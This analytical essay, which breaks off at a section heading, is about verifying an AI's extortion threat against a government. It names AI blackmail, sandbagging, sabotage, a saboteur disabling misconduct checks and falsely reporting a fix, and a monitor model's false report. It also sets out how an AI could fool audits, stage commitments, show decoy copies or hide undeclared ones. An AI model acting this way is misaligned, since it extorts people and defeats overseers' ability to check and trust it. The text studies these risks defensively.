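Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Marks and colleagues taught a model about supposed biases in the systems scoring its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective.

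Human teams are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the same job. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes these agents, which let researchers repeat an experiment many times and compare tools.

AuditBench is the largest of these comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They did this in two ways, training on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success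 if any was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the target, and the most successful of these raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the network's internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which combined that training with example conversations.

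One planted behaviour depends on a condition, as a threat does. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools for looking inside the network helped. But the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on each of two versions of the model when it used a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to the condition.

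A verifier facing a threat has an easier search than the auditor in AuditBench, because the AI has already stated the condition. But the verifier has to decide whether the stated behaviour is real, whereas the auditor only had to name it. The planted behaviours in AuditBench also came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues say may make them easier to find than goals that develop more diffusely.

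### Reading words the model has not said

A newer method is better suited to finding out why a model acts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's internal activity disposes it to say, whether or not it ever says them. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 sample texts. The average is a table of numbers, J. Every language model also contains a table, W, that turns the final activations into a score for each word or part of a word. If h stands for the activations that the verifier wants to read, the lens scores every word, apart from a rescaling step, as

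W × J × h

and displays the words with the highest scores.

To check that the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output just before the model answered. When they replaced the internal representation of soccer with that of rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They also applied the lens to the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's earlier experiments. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" during the shutdown announcement, and "threatening" and "solution" just before its turn to respond. In a staged refusal, a verifier could look for a similar sequence, from recognising the refusal to weighing the options for retaliation.

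The lens can sometimes reveal a planted objective even when nothing has triggered it. In the model from the 2025 auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. In a different model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared only when it received ordinary coding requests, not on other subjects. If a disposition to retaliate also showed up only in relevant contexts, the lens might show nothing until the verifier staged a refusal.

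Those words were also common earlier in training, before the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. A word in the readout therefore doesn't establish how the model will behave.

Two other results could help a verifier who suspects that an AI is playing a part. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to play a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in its internal activity at the start of its turn, but they did not when it was speaking as itself. When researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it did not prefer, it went on to defend that option in 88% of cases, but "BUT" appeared strongly in its internal activity. If an AI said it would retaliate while a similar objection appeared in its internal activity, the verifier would have some reason to doubt it. Neither experiment involved a model that had retrained itself to play a part, so the absence of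 these signs would be much weaker evidence that the AI was sincere.

The lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together, a limitation that matters especially for conditional commitments. A readout containing "refuse", "attack" and "government" would look the same whether the model planned to attack if the government refused or had decided not to attack. To tell which, the verifier would have to vary the situation or intervene and see what changed.

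The lens also misses a great deal, because the part of the activations it reads accounts for at most a tenth of their variation, and well-practised behaviour can bypass that part. A commitment that training had made automatic might therefore be harder to see than one the model was still deliberating about. For reasons like these, Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient, and describe the lens as one addition to an auditor's tools. Theoretical results also show that a model can contain hidden behaviours that no efficient test will find, and experiments have shown that models can sometimes influence the readings of monitors that track their internal activity.

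### When the AI wants its goal found

Auditing methods are designed for models that hide their goals, and the designers mostly worry that a dangerous model will pass as safe. But an AI that wants to be believed will readily claim to want revenge, whether or not it does, so methods that work by getting a model to reveal a goal lose much of their value. The verifier then worries mainly about false positives, where the audit finds a commitment that isn't there.

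Suppose that 30 of every 100 AIs making such a claim are really bound and the other 70 are bluffing. If an audit detects 80% of real commitments and wrongly reports a commitment in 10% of bluffers, it will flag 24 of the bound AIs and 7 of the bluffers. The chance that a flagged AI is really bound is then 24 out of 31, or about 77%.

If bluffers stage their commitment well enough to raise the false-positive rate to 60%, the audit still detects 24 of the bound AIs, but it also wrongly finds a commitment in 42 of the bluffers. The chance that a positive result is correct falls to 24 out of 66, or about 36%, only slightly above the verifier's initial 30%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the audit's usefulness depends on the false-positive rate. If that rate reached 80%, the same as the detection rate, either result would leave the verifier's estimate at 30%.

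This could change the government's decision. Suppose a bound AI always retaliates after a refusal, a bluffer never does, and the chance of harm after a concession is still 20%. After a positive result from the better audit, q − r is 0.57, which is above the running example's threshold of 0.2, so the government should concede. With staging, q − r is 0.16, which is below the threshold, so the government should refuse.

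A second audit helps only if its errors are independent of the first's, because it adds nothing if the same staging fools both audits in the same cases. With independent errors, two positive results would raise the 30% probability to about 96% if each audit had a 10% false-positive rate, but to only 43% if the rate were 60%.

If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the AI is bound falls to about 9% without staging and 18% with it. Either figure might be low enough to justify refusing when the threshold is 20%. When the threatened harm is catastrophic and the threshold is 2%, no result from either audit would lower the probability enough to justify refusing on that ground alone.

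Measurements of the false-positive rate would therefore be more useful to a government than further improvements in detection, but the experiments provide few. AuditBench cannot supply a rate because the auditor made ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by altering their activations, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The auditor then wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

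The most direct evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators. One team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three benign ones. It also gave models harmless quirks that might make them look suspicious. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three benign ones and missing one of the underperformers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right.

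Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a better result from Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to conceal it, which makes the models more like an AI that is willing to be found out. A human auditor worked with an AI agent that had produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Within two hours, the auditor judged each of the three more than 97% likely to be a saboteur, and each of two benign models less than 50% likely. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company, but they don't claim this for models that hide their aims or recognise tests.

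These samples are tiny. Even if the benign models were random draws from some larger group, three false alarms out of three would be consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 29% to 100%, and none out of two with any rate up to about 84%. Taylor and colleagues say that their own game is too small to estimate error rates. The benign models in the two games were also not pretending to have a goal, so these results don't rule out a false-positive rate of 60% for an AI that was pretending.

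Taylor and colleagues found underperformance easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of every underperforming model, although it sometimes improved benign models too. They therefore recommend that developers train underperformance away instead of relying on detection. A government can try this on the copy it holds, but the AI is unlikely to let it retrain the copy that controls the attack.

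Finding a genuine goal may not be enough either. In one transcript that Treutlein and colleagues publish, a saboteur states in its private reasoning that its real goal is to sabotage Anthropic. It then considers whether it is in a test, and refuses an unauthorised request as company policy requires. A verifier who read only the stated goal would have predicted the wrong action.

### Whether the model knows the refusal is staged

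Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for any test of behaviour. In the Anthropic experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was in a test. Newer models may recognise tests without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues examined about 94,000 points in test transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. At 198 of them, another interpretability method indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although the model did not say so in its output. That is only 0.2%, but a verifier still can't take a model's silence as proof that it believes the scenario.

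They also used the lens to score evaluation awareness by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared. Twelve of 16 evaluation sets scored higher than real coding sessions, and the blackmail test was among the highest. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets where they tried it, but the model still recognized to some extent that it was being tested.

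An intervention showed that this recognition affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the internal representations of about 30 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "scenario", the model said this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs it still declined for ethical reasons, so its good conduct did not depend only on recognising the test.

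In ordinary safety tests, evaluation awareness tends to make a model look better behaved than it is. In a staged refusal, it could make the model look worse behaved than it is. A bluffing AI that recognises the test has a strong reason to retaliate, because a simulated attack does it no harm and makes its threat more believable. A bound AI would also retaliate, so the verifier learns almost nothing from retaliation in a test that the model has recognised.

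Suppose a bluffing model recognises 70% of staged refusals as staged and retaliates in all of those. It takes the other 30% to be real and retaliates in only 10% of them. The verifier sees retaliation in 73% of the runs and advises the government to concede. But if the model would recognise a real refusal as real, q is only 0.1, and the government should refuse.

The verifier could repeat the runs while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. If suppression reduced recognition from 70% to 3%, as it did for spoken awareness in the blackmail experiment, this model would retaliate in about 13% of the runs. A bound model's rate should stay high, so a large drop would be good evidence of a bluff. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the model might still recognise the test through concepts the verifier had not suppressed.

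An AI could also make the opposite mistake and take a real refusal for a test. If it controlled real weapons or systems, it might then carry out an attack that it had meant to carry out only in tests. In the example, if the model mistook 5% of real refusals for tests, q would rise from 0.1 to about 0.145. The decision would not change, because q would still be below the threshold of 0.2, but a bluffing AI able to cause a catastrophe could be dangerous because of this mistake alone.

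### Letting another AI read the network

Human verifiers may be too slow and limited to read a large network, but an advanced AI might do it much better. There is a good argument that such a verifier would have the advantage over a bluffer because, like the attackers of tamper-resistant models, it moves second and can try experiments that the bluffer did not anticipate. Disguising a network may also be harder than reading one, because a single test can expose the disguise. An AI that is really bound would benefit from being understood, so it could help by supplying its training records and old weights.

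Some of the weaknesses of current AI auditors also look fixable. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered a text-completion tool, the auditor never used it. In other runs, it had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help to use such tools well. Auditing with AI is also easy to scale up. Anthropic used *Petri* (2025), a tool in which AI agents test other models, to run 111 kinds of scenario on 14 leading models.

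In the sabotage game, however, the AI auditor's own report and scores picked out only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had usually flagged the sabotage correctly, but the auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts. If an AI verifier reported only an overall probability, a failure of this kind could go unnoticed.

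A verifier may not be able to understand a network even if it is more capable than that network. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, although a human brain is vastly more complex. Years of attempts to reproduce how the nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans* works have mostly failed, even though it has only 302 neurons. She expects that an AI judging another AI's honesty would have to rely partly on the other's origins, history and small inconsistencies in behaviour. If she is right, even better verifiers would still be making informed guesses.

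The government would also need a reason to trust the verifier. The verifier might share the threatening AI's goals, want the government to concede for reasons of its own, or make mistakes. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help monitor AI agents and assess new models, which is why Treutlein and colleagues studied sabotage. When asked to repair a crashed program that checked AI outputs for signs of misconduct, one of their saboteur models disabled the checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. One of the benign models also gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor.

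A small chance that the verifier is corrupt can undo much of the benefit of an accurate audit. The earlier audit, with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate, gave a 77% chance that the AI was bound. If there is a 10% chance that the verifier is corrupt and would report a commitment whatever it found, that figure falls to about 65%. If the chance of corruption is 30%, it falls to 50%.

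Leskelä's proposed arbitrator, a powerful system that checks commitments for other AIs, would partly address this. If several parties build the arbitrator together and watch each other do it, none of them can easily bias it in secret. She suggests that the builders could be people at AI companies and safety organisations, or AI systems that expect to benefit from reliable agreements. A single agent that others already find unusually trustworthy could also take on the role. A government might prefer a version built by several countries with different interests. The arbitrator would have to exist before the threat, since there would be no time to build one afterwards, and the threatening AI must have had no part in building it.

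A government can also test a verifier without understanding how it works. Officials could give it a mixture of models, some with planted commitments and others trained only to appear committed, without saying which are which. This would measure how often the verifier mistakes pretence for commitment, at least for the kinds of pretence the officials thought to include. They could also have verifiers from different developers check the same model separately, though agreement would mean less if the verifiers had learned from similar data or could communicate.

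An AI verifier is easier to rely on when it exposes a bluff than when it certifies that a threat is real. If it reports that a particular reply makes the model back down, the government's own staff can send that reply to the disclosed model many times and count the results. They would still have to check whether the model recognised the test, but they wouldn't need to take the verifier's word for what the model did. No single experiment can confirm a report that no such reply exists.

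## Checking that the disclosed copy is the one that would act

What a verifier learns by testing a disclosed model matters only if that model would carry out the threat, rather than an older version, a copy with different fine-tuning or an unrelated model. The verifier therefore has three questions to answer, and each needs its own evidence:

- Are the disclosed weights the ones running on a particular machine?
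- Does that machine control the threatened action?
- Do other copies exist that could carry out the action or call it off?

Even if engineers prove that a server is running exactly the disclosed weights, that server might have no access to the systems the AI has threatened, or a second server in another country might also have access to them.

Ruling out other copies is the hardest part because software is easy to copy and store. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. An inspector who finds one copy still doesn't know how many others exist, and someone could make another an hour later.

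### Matching the weights to a running model

Most available tools check only which weights are running. Many were developed for customers who rent a model from a cloud provider and want to know that they are getting the one they paid for.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Two files are identical | Very low | Which file a machine has loaded |
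| Statistical test of outputs | The machine's answers resemble the disclosed model's | Many sample answers | Small or rarely visible differences |
| Check on recorded inference | The disclosed weights would have given almost exactly the recorded answers | One extra run over the text | Anything missing from the records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights produced a given output from a given input | Heavy computation | Which machine did it, and what else it ran |
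| Hardware attestation | A particular chip loaded particular software | Secure chips, and trust in their makers | Other machines, and flaws in the chip |

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the AI publishes a fingerprint when it makes its threat, the verifier can later confirm that the file it received is the file the AI committed to. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not whether the difference is dangerous, because even a harmless change alters the fingerprint.

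Statistical tests compare behaviour instead. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Gao and co-authors that needs only samples of text from the two models, and another by Zhu and co-authors that typically compares each answer from the machine with 100 from a trusted copy. Zhu's test could not reliably distinguish a model from a version with its weights rounded to 8 bits. A new goal that affects behaviour only after a refusal might change ordinary answers even less than rounding does.

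A more exact method uses records of inference, the process of running a trained model on an input. The verifier could run a recorded request through the disclosed weights and check whether the answer matches the recorded one, but the answers often differ even when the disclosed weights produced both. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, or on the same hardware when the operations run in a different order. These differences can build up until the answers diverge. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of a model on the same input, with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers.

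Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The program running it adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number from which anyone can regenerate exactly the same noise. The total for token i is

total = score + T × noise

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The verifier computes these totals with the disclosed weights and the recorded seed, then measures how far the recorded token falls short of the verifier's top choice. If the recorded token scores 9.98 and the top choice 10.00, the gap is probably rounding error. If gaps of 3 or 4 keep appearing, the machine probably used different weights or settings.

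Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and it adds no overhead for the machine's operator. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the basic version missed the smallest changes when the honest baseline mixed different processors. A related method, which compares compressed records of the network's internal activity, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit rounding. However, it shows only that the disclosed weights could have processed the text, not that they wrote it.

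Karvonen and colleagues tested rounding, wrong settings and simulated bugs. They did not test two models that differ only in how they would react to a rare event, the difference that matters to a threatened government. Even in the milder cases they tested, more than 95% of tokens often matched the reference, so logs of ordinary work would be weak evidence that the disclosed model is the one running. The government would learn more by checking the messages in which the AI made its demands, if the AI supplied the seeds and the full input. A match would show that the disclosed model is conducting the negotiation, but another model might still control the attack.

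### Proofs and signed statements

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a model with particular weights produces a particular output from a particular input. The prover keeps the weights secret but publishes a commitment to them, which works like a fingerprint. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier checks this commitment against the announced identity of the model and then checks a separate proof for each layer of the network.

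This might appeal to an AI that fears what its weights would reveal. But without the weights, the verifier could not look inside the network or freely search for replies that make the AI back down. The verifier would need a new proof from the AI for every input it tried.

Each proof takes a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights, and that checking the proof took only 2.36 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with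 0.125 to 13 billion weights. The tasks differ, so these times are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that occasional spot checks are now practical on small models, though the largest current models are far bigger.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a check that takes much less computation, in which the verifier examines one path through the network instead of the whole calculation. Committing to the record of a run takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes.

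*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites work showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little compute. Even a flawless proof covers only one calculation, which the AI could have run on a machine that has nothing to do with the attack.

Hardware attestation ties software to a machine. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement about the software it has loaded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, describes certificates in which AI chips would sign a record of which model produced which output. A limited version already exists, and the UK AI Security Institute has used similar hardware in a pilot that ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. However, published hardware attacks have undermined attestation,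 and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips will be robust. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would cost $120 billion.

### Which machine holds the controls

A machine running the disclosed weights can retaliate only if it is connected to the means of harm. The verifier could look for access keys, network links and records of past commands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. If the AI agreed to a harmless demonstration, such as displaying a chosen word on a system it claims to control, this record could show that the command left the data centre at the right moment.

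The demonstration would show that the machine can send commands, but the machine might only be passing on another model's decisions, and other machines might be able to send the same commands.

Inspectors could learn more by going to the machine, tracing its connections and disconnecting them one at a time. But if the AI's only acting copy were in that building, letting them in would allow the government to shut it down. An AI with acting copies elsewhere could admit inspectors without that risk, but examining one copy would not establish what the others would do. This is a reason to expect AIs to offer remote checks, which are mostly about the weights.

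### What a match is worth

A decoy copy is shown to inspectors but differs from the copy that would decide or act. The verifier's main problem is that a match between the disclosed weights and the inspected records is evidence that the disclosed copy is the real one only to the extent that a decoy would have failed to match.

The quality of the evidence from matching records depends heavily on who picks them. Suppose the verifier starts out 60% confident that the disclosed copy is the one that would act, and that if it is, the records will match 99% of the time. If the AI chose which records to hand over, a decoy's records would match just as often, so the verifier should stay at 60% after a match. If the verifier chose the records at random from everything the acting machine had produced, and a decoy would pass only 10% of the time, a match should raise its confidence to about 94%.

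The effect on the government's decision depends on both q, the chance of retaliation after a refusal, and r, the chance of harm after a concession. Suppose tests of the disclosed copy give q = 0.9 and r = 0.05. If a different copy is in control, the tests provide no information about it, and the verifier has to guess, here q = 0.1 and r = 0.7. The table averages the two cases and uses the running example's threshold of 0.2 for conceding.

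| Confidence that the disclosed copy would act | q | r | q − r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | Refuse |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 | Concede |
| 94% | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.76 | Concede |

The break-even point is about 55%, but it would be only 12.5% if r were zero in every case. So most of the need to authenticate the copy in this example comes from doubt about what would happen after a concession.

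If the disclosed copy doesn't match the one in operation, the mismatch is hard to interpret. A bluffing AI might show inspectors a vengeful copy while a more cautious one makes the decisions. An AI that intends to attack even if governments make concessions might show them a copy that honours concessions. The mismatch might also have an innocent cause, such as a software update. The verifier should give the tests of the disclosed copy less weight, but it has no evidence that the threat is empty.

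### Counting chips because nobody can count files

A copy needs hardware to act, so proposals for verifying international AI agreements count chips and data centres. Baker and colleagues explain that electricity has too many other uses to serve as a measure, while stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track. In their framework, operators declare their large data centres and what those data centres run. The verifier then has to establish that the declarations are accurate, the declared models comply with the rules, the data centres run nothing else on a large scale, and nobody has a large hidden data centre.

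Compute accounting means checking that the known data centres run nothing else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the hardware could issue a receipt for every job, and that the receipts should add up to the data centre's total capacity. Suppose a centre has 1,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 720,000 chip-hours, and the receipts account for 700,000. The missing 20,000 are less than 3% of the total, but they equal about 28 chips running all month. That gap would hardly matter when enforcing a ban on enormous training runs, but if the threatening model needs eight chips, three undeclared copies could have run the whole time.

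Power meters outside the chips could provide a separate check, but Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could hide. The energy needed for a given amount of computation varies with how the operator runs the chips, so very different workloads can produce the same reading. Re-running the declared work under known conditions greatly reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it.

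*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a related check that compares a chip's electrical signature with recordings of declared work. An alarm shows only that the chip ran something unlike its declaration. The alarm was on more than 99% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and the check failed when its reference recordings left out a declared workload. An extra copy with slightly different weights would presumably draw current much as the declared model does, so the check might not detect it.

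All of these checks apply to data centres the verifier already knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden facilities is the first part of verification to fail as the facilities get smaller. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment, so satellites can usually find it if nobody tries to hide it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier of satellite images discussed in the paper found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

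Sales records help only partly. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They say that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They add that the 10,000 figure rests on one analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

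Even the strictest proposal would not rule out undeclared copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with 600 billion weights at one byte each. Because the proposal aims to stop the training of more capable systems, everyone could obey it while an undeclared copy of a large existing model ran in an office.

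Baker and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their scheme, which covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. Small deployments of frontier models could be dangerous and might escape it. The power they draw could fall within a meter's margin of error, and they involve too few people for whistleblower programmes or interviews to work reliably. Chip security features and devices that record traffic between chips might catch them, but neither is ready for this use. The proposal to fingerprint a data centre's traffic excludes undeclared computing.

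An AI acting on its own would probably leave less human evidence than a secret government programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests following the money spent on chips and data centres, and tracking the hundreds or thousands of specialists who could contribute to frontier AI. But someone who copies a finished model needs no chip designers and little money.

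These proposals have to cope with states and companies that may be hiding their own activities. A government looking for an extorting AI has an advantage, because the owner of a data centre where the AI has rented or stolen computing time may not know it is there and would usually be glad to help look. Cloud companies could search their machines for files with the disclosed fingerprint, which would find exact copies but miss any copy that had received even a little extra training.

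### What inspecting a sample would miss

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of auditing it discusses, with short-notice visits and monitoring meant to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

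Suppose the AI declares 100 sites and says that all of them run the disclosed weights, but five hold a different copy. The verifier inspects 20 sites at random, and an inspection always recognises a different copy. The chance of missing all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

Each factor is the chance that one more of the five sites is among the 80 that the inspectors skip, given that the earlier ones were too. The verifier would therefore find nothing wrong about 32% of the time. To get that below 5%, it would have to inspect 45 sites.

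If only one of 100 sites holds a different copy, inspecting 20 sites misses it 80% of the time, and the verifier would need to inspect 95 to cut that chance to 5%. Sampling works well against widespread cheating, but the AI may need only one different copy.

The inspections don't cover undeclared sites. If the verifier thought there was a 30% chance of a copy at an undeclared site, finding all 100 declared sites in order should leave that estimate at about 30%, because an AI with a hidden copy would have strong reason to keep its declared sites in order. The results also go out of date quickly, since someone could replace the weights at an inspected site the next day.

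### The comparison with nuclear warheads

Arms control has a similar problem. When a state promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors want to know that the objects it hands over are genuine, but the state doesn't want them to learn how its warheads work. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

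The inspectors first obtain a reference warhead, for example by picking one at random from the state's deployed missiles, where fakes are unlikely. They then shine a beam of neutrons through both the reference and the object they want to check, and an array of detectors behind each one counts the neutrons that get through. The state secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector, the state preloads it with 700, and the final count is 1,000. Another detector might start at 400 and receive 600. Since a genuine warhead brings every detector to 1,000, the final counts reveal nothing about its design. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector instead of 300 would bring that detector's count to 1,100.

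The state could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which preloaded array goes behind the reference and which behind the other object. If the state prepared one array for a fake, that array ends up behind the genuine warhead half the time and produces the wrong total. Over five independent rounds, the chance of catching this cheating is about 97%. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and co-authors demonstrated the comparison in a laboratory, using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

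The method can show that the object in front of the inspectors matches a genuine warhead, but not whether the state has hidden others. For those, inspectors depend on declarations, site visits, satellite images, and accounting for the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that warheads require. These materials are scarce and hard to produce, which limits how many warheads a state could have.

A single copy of disclosed weights is easier to authenticate than a single warhead, because the verifier has the complete file and can use a fingerprint to confirm that another file is identical. But no scarce ingredient limits the number of copies the way plutonium limits the number of warheads. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but millions of them are in ordinary commercial use, and a small number can run a copy.

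### One copy can make a threat, but every copy has to keep a promise

The threat is real if one bound copy controls the attack and no other copy can stop it, even when the other copies would prefer to back down. The verifier can examine the acting copy and its connections to see whether it accepts orders, updates or shutdown commands from elsewhere. A surviving backup, for example, undoes the binding only if something can put it in charge.

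If an AI promises to hold back once a government concedes, the promise applies to every copy that could do the harm. If a hundred copies keep the promise and one does not, the government suffers the attack it made the concession to prevent. The government cannot rule this out by examining the copy that made the promise, however thoroughly it does so.

The decision rule shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that some undeclared copy attacks whatever the government does. Assume that this is independent of what the disclosed copy does, and that a second attack would add no further loss. The government then escapes harm only if the disclosed copy and all the undeclared ones hold back, so

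new q = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − h)

Subtracting one from the other gives

new q − new r = (q − r)(1 − h)

Suppose the disclosed copy has q = 0.9 and r = 0.05, and h is 0.5. The undeclared copies raise the chance of harm after a refusal only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.95, but they raise the chance of harm after a concession from 0.05 to 0.525. Conceding therefore no longer makes harm unlikely, which was the assurance the AI was offering, and the difference between the two chances halves to 0.425. At a threshold of 0.2, conceding is still the better choice until h reaches about 0.76. If the threatened loss is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.02, refusing becomes the better choice only when h exceeds about 0.98.

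More copies could raise h quickly. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of attacking after a concession, h would be 40% with ten copies and 79% with thirty.

The AI could reasonably reply that copies of the same model are not independent. If they all have identical weights, a test that shows one keeping its word is good evidence about the rest, and h might stay close to zero however many there were. But the verifier cannot confirm that copies it has never seen are identical. Some might predate the retraining and lack any disposition to hold back after a concession. Even an exact copy could attack by mistake if it was out of contact when the government gave in.

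Undeclared copies can also weaken the threat if one of them is able and willing to call off the attack. If the verifier put the chance of this at 50%, q would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, which weakens the case for conceding about as much as the hidden attackers did. But such a copy needs a route into the acting copy, and an inspection of the acting copy might find that route. A hidden attacker needs only its own access to the target, so even a perfect inspection of the acting copy could miss it.

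The government could get better assurance from a measure that works against every copy at once. If the AI's attack depended on a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw, changing the password or repairing the flaw would stop that attack without anyone having to count the copies. The AI would be unlikely to reveal the weakness before it was paid, because the government could then fix it and end the threat.

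## Deciding what to do with an incompletely verified threat

A government that cannot block every copy at once still has to answer the AI, probably with several checks unfinished. The verifier can combine its results into an estimate of q, the chance of retaliation after a refusal, and compare it with r, the chance of harm after a concession. If conceding means a loss of 20 and retaliation a loss of 100, the earlier rule says that the government should concede when q − r is above 0.2.

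### Combining the checks

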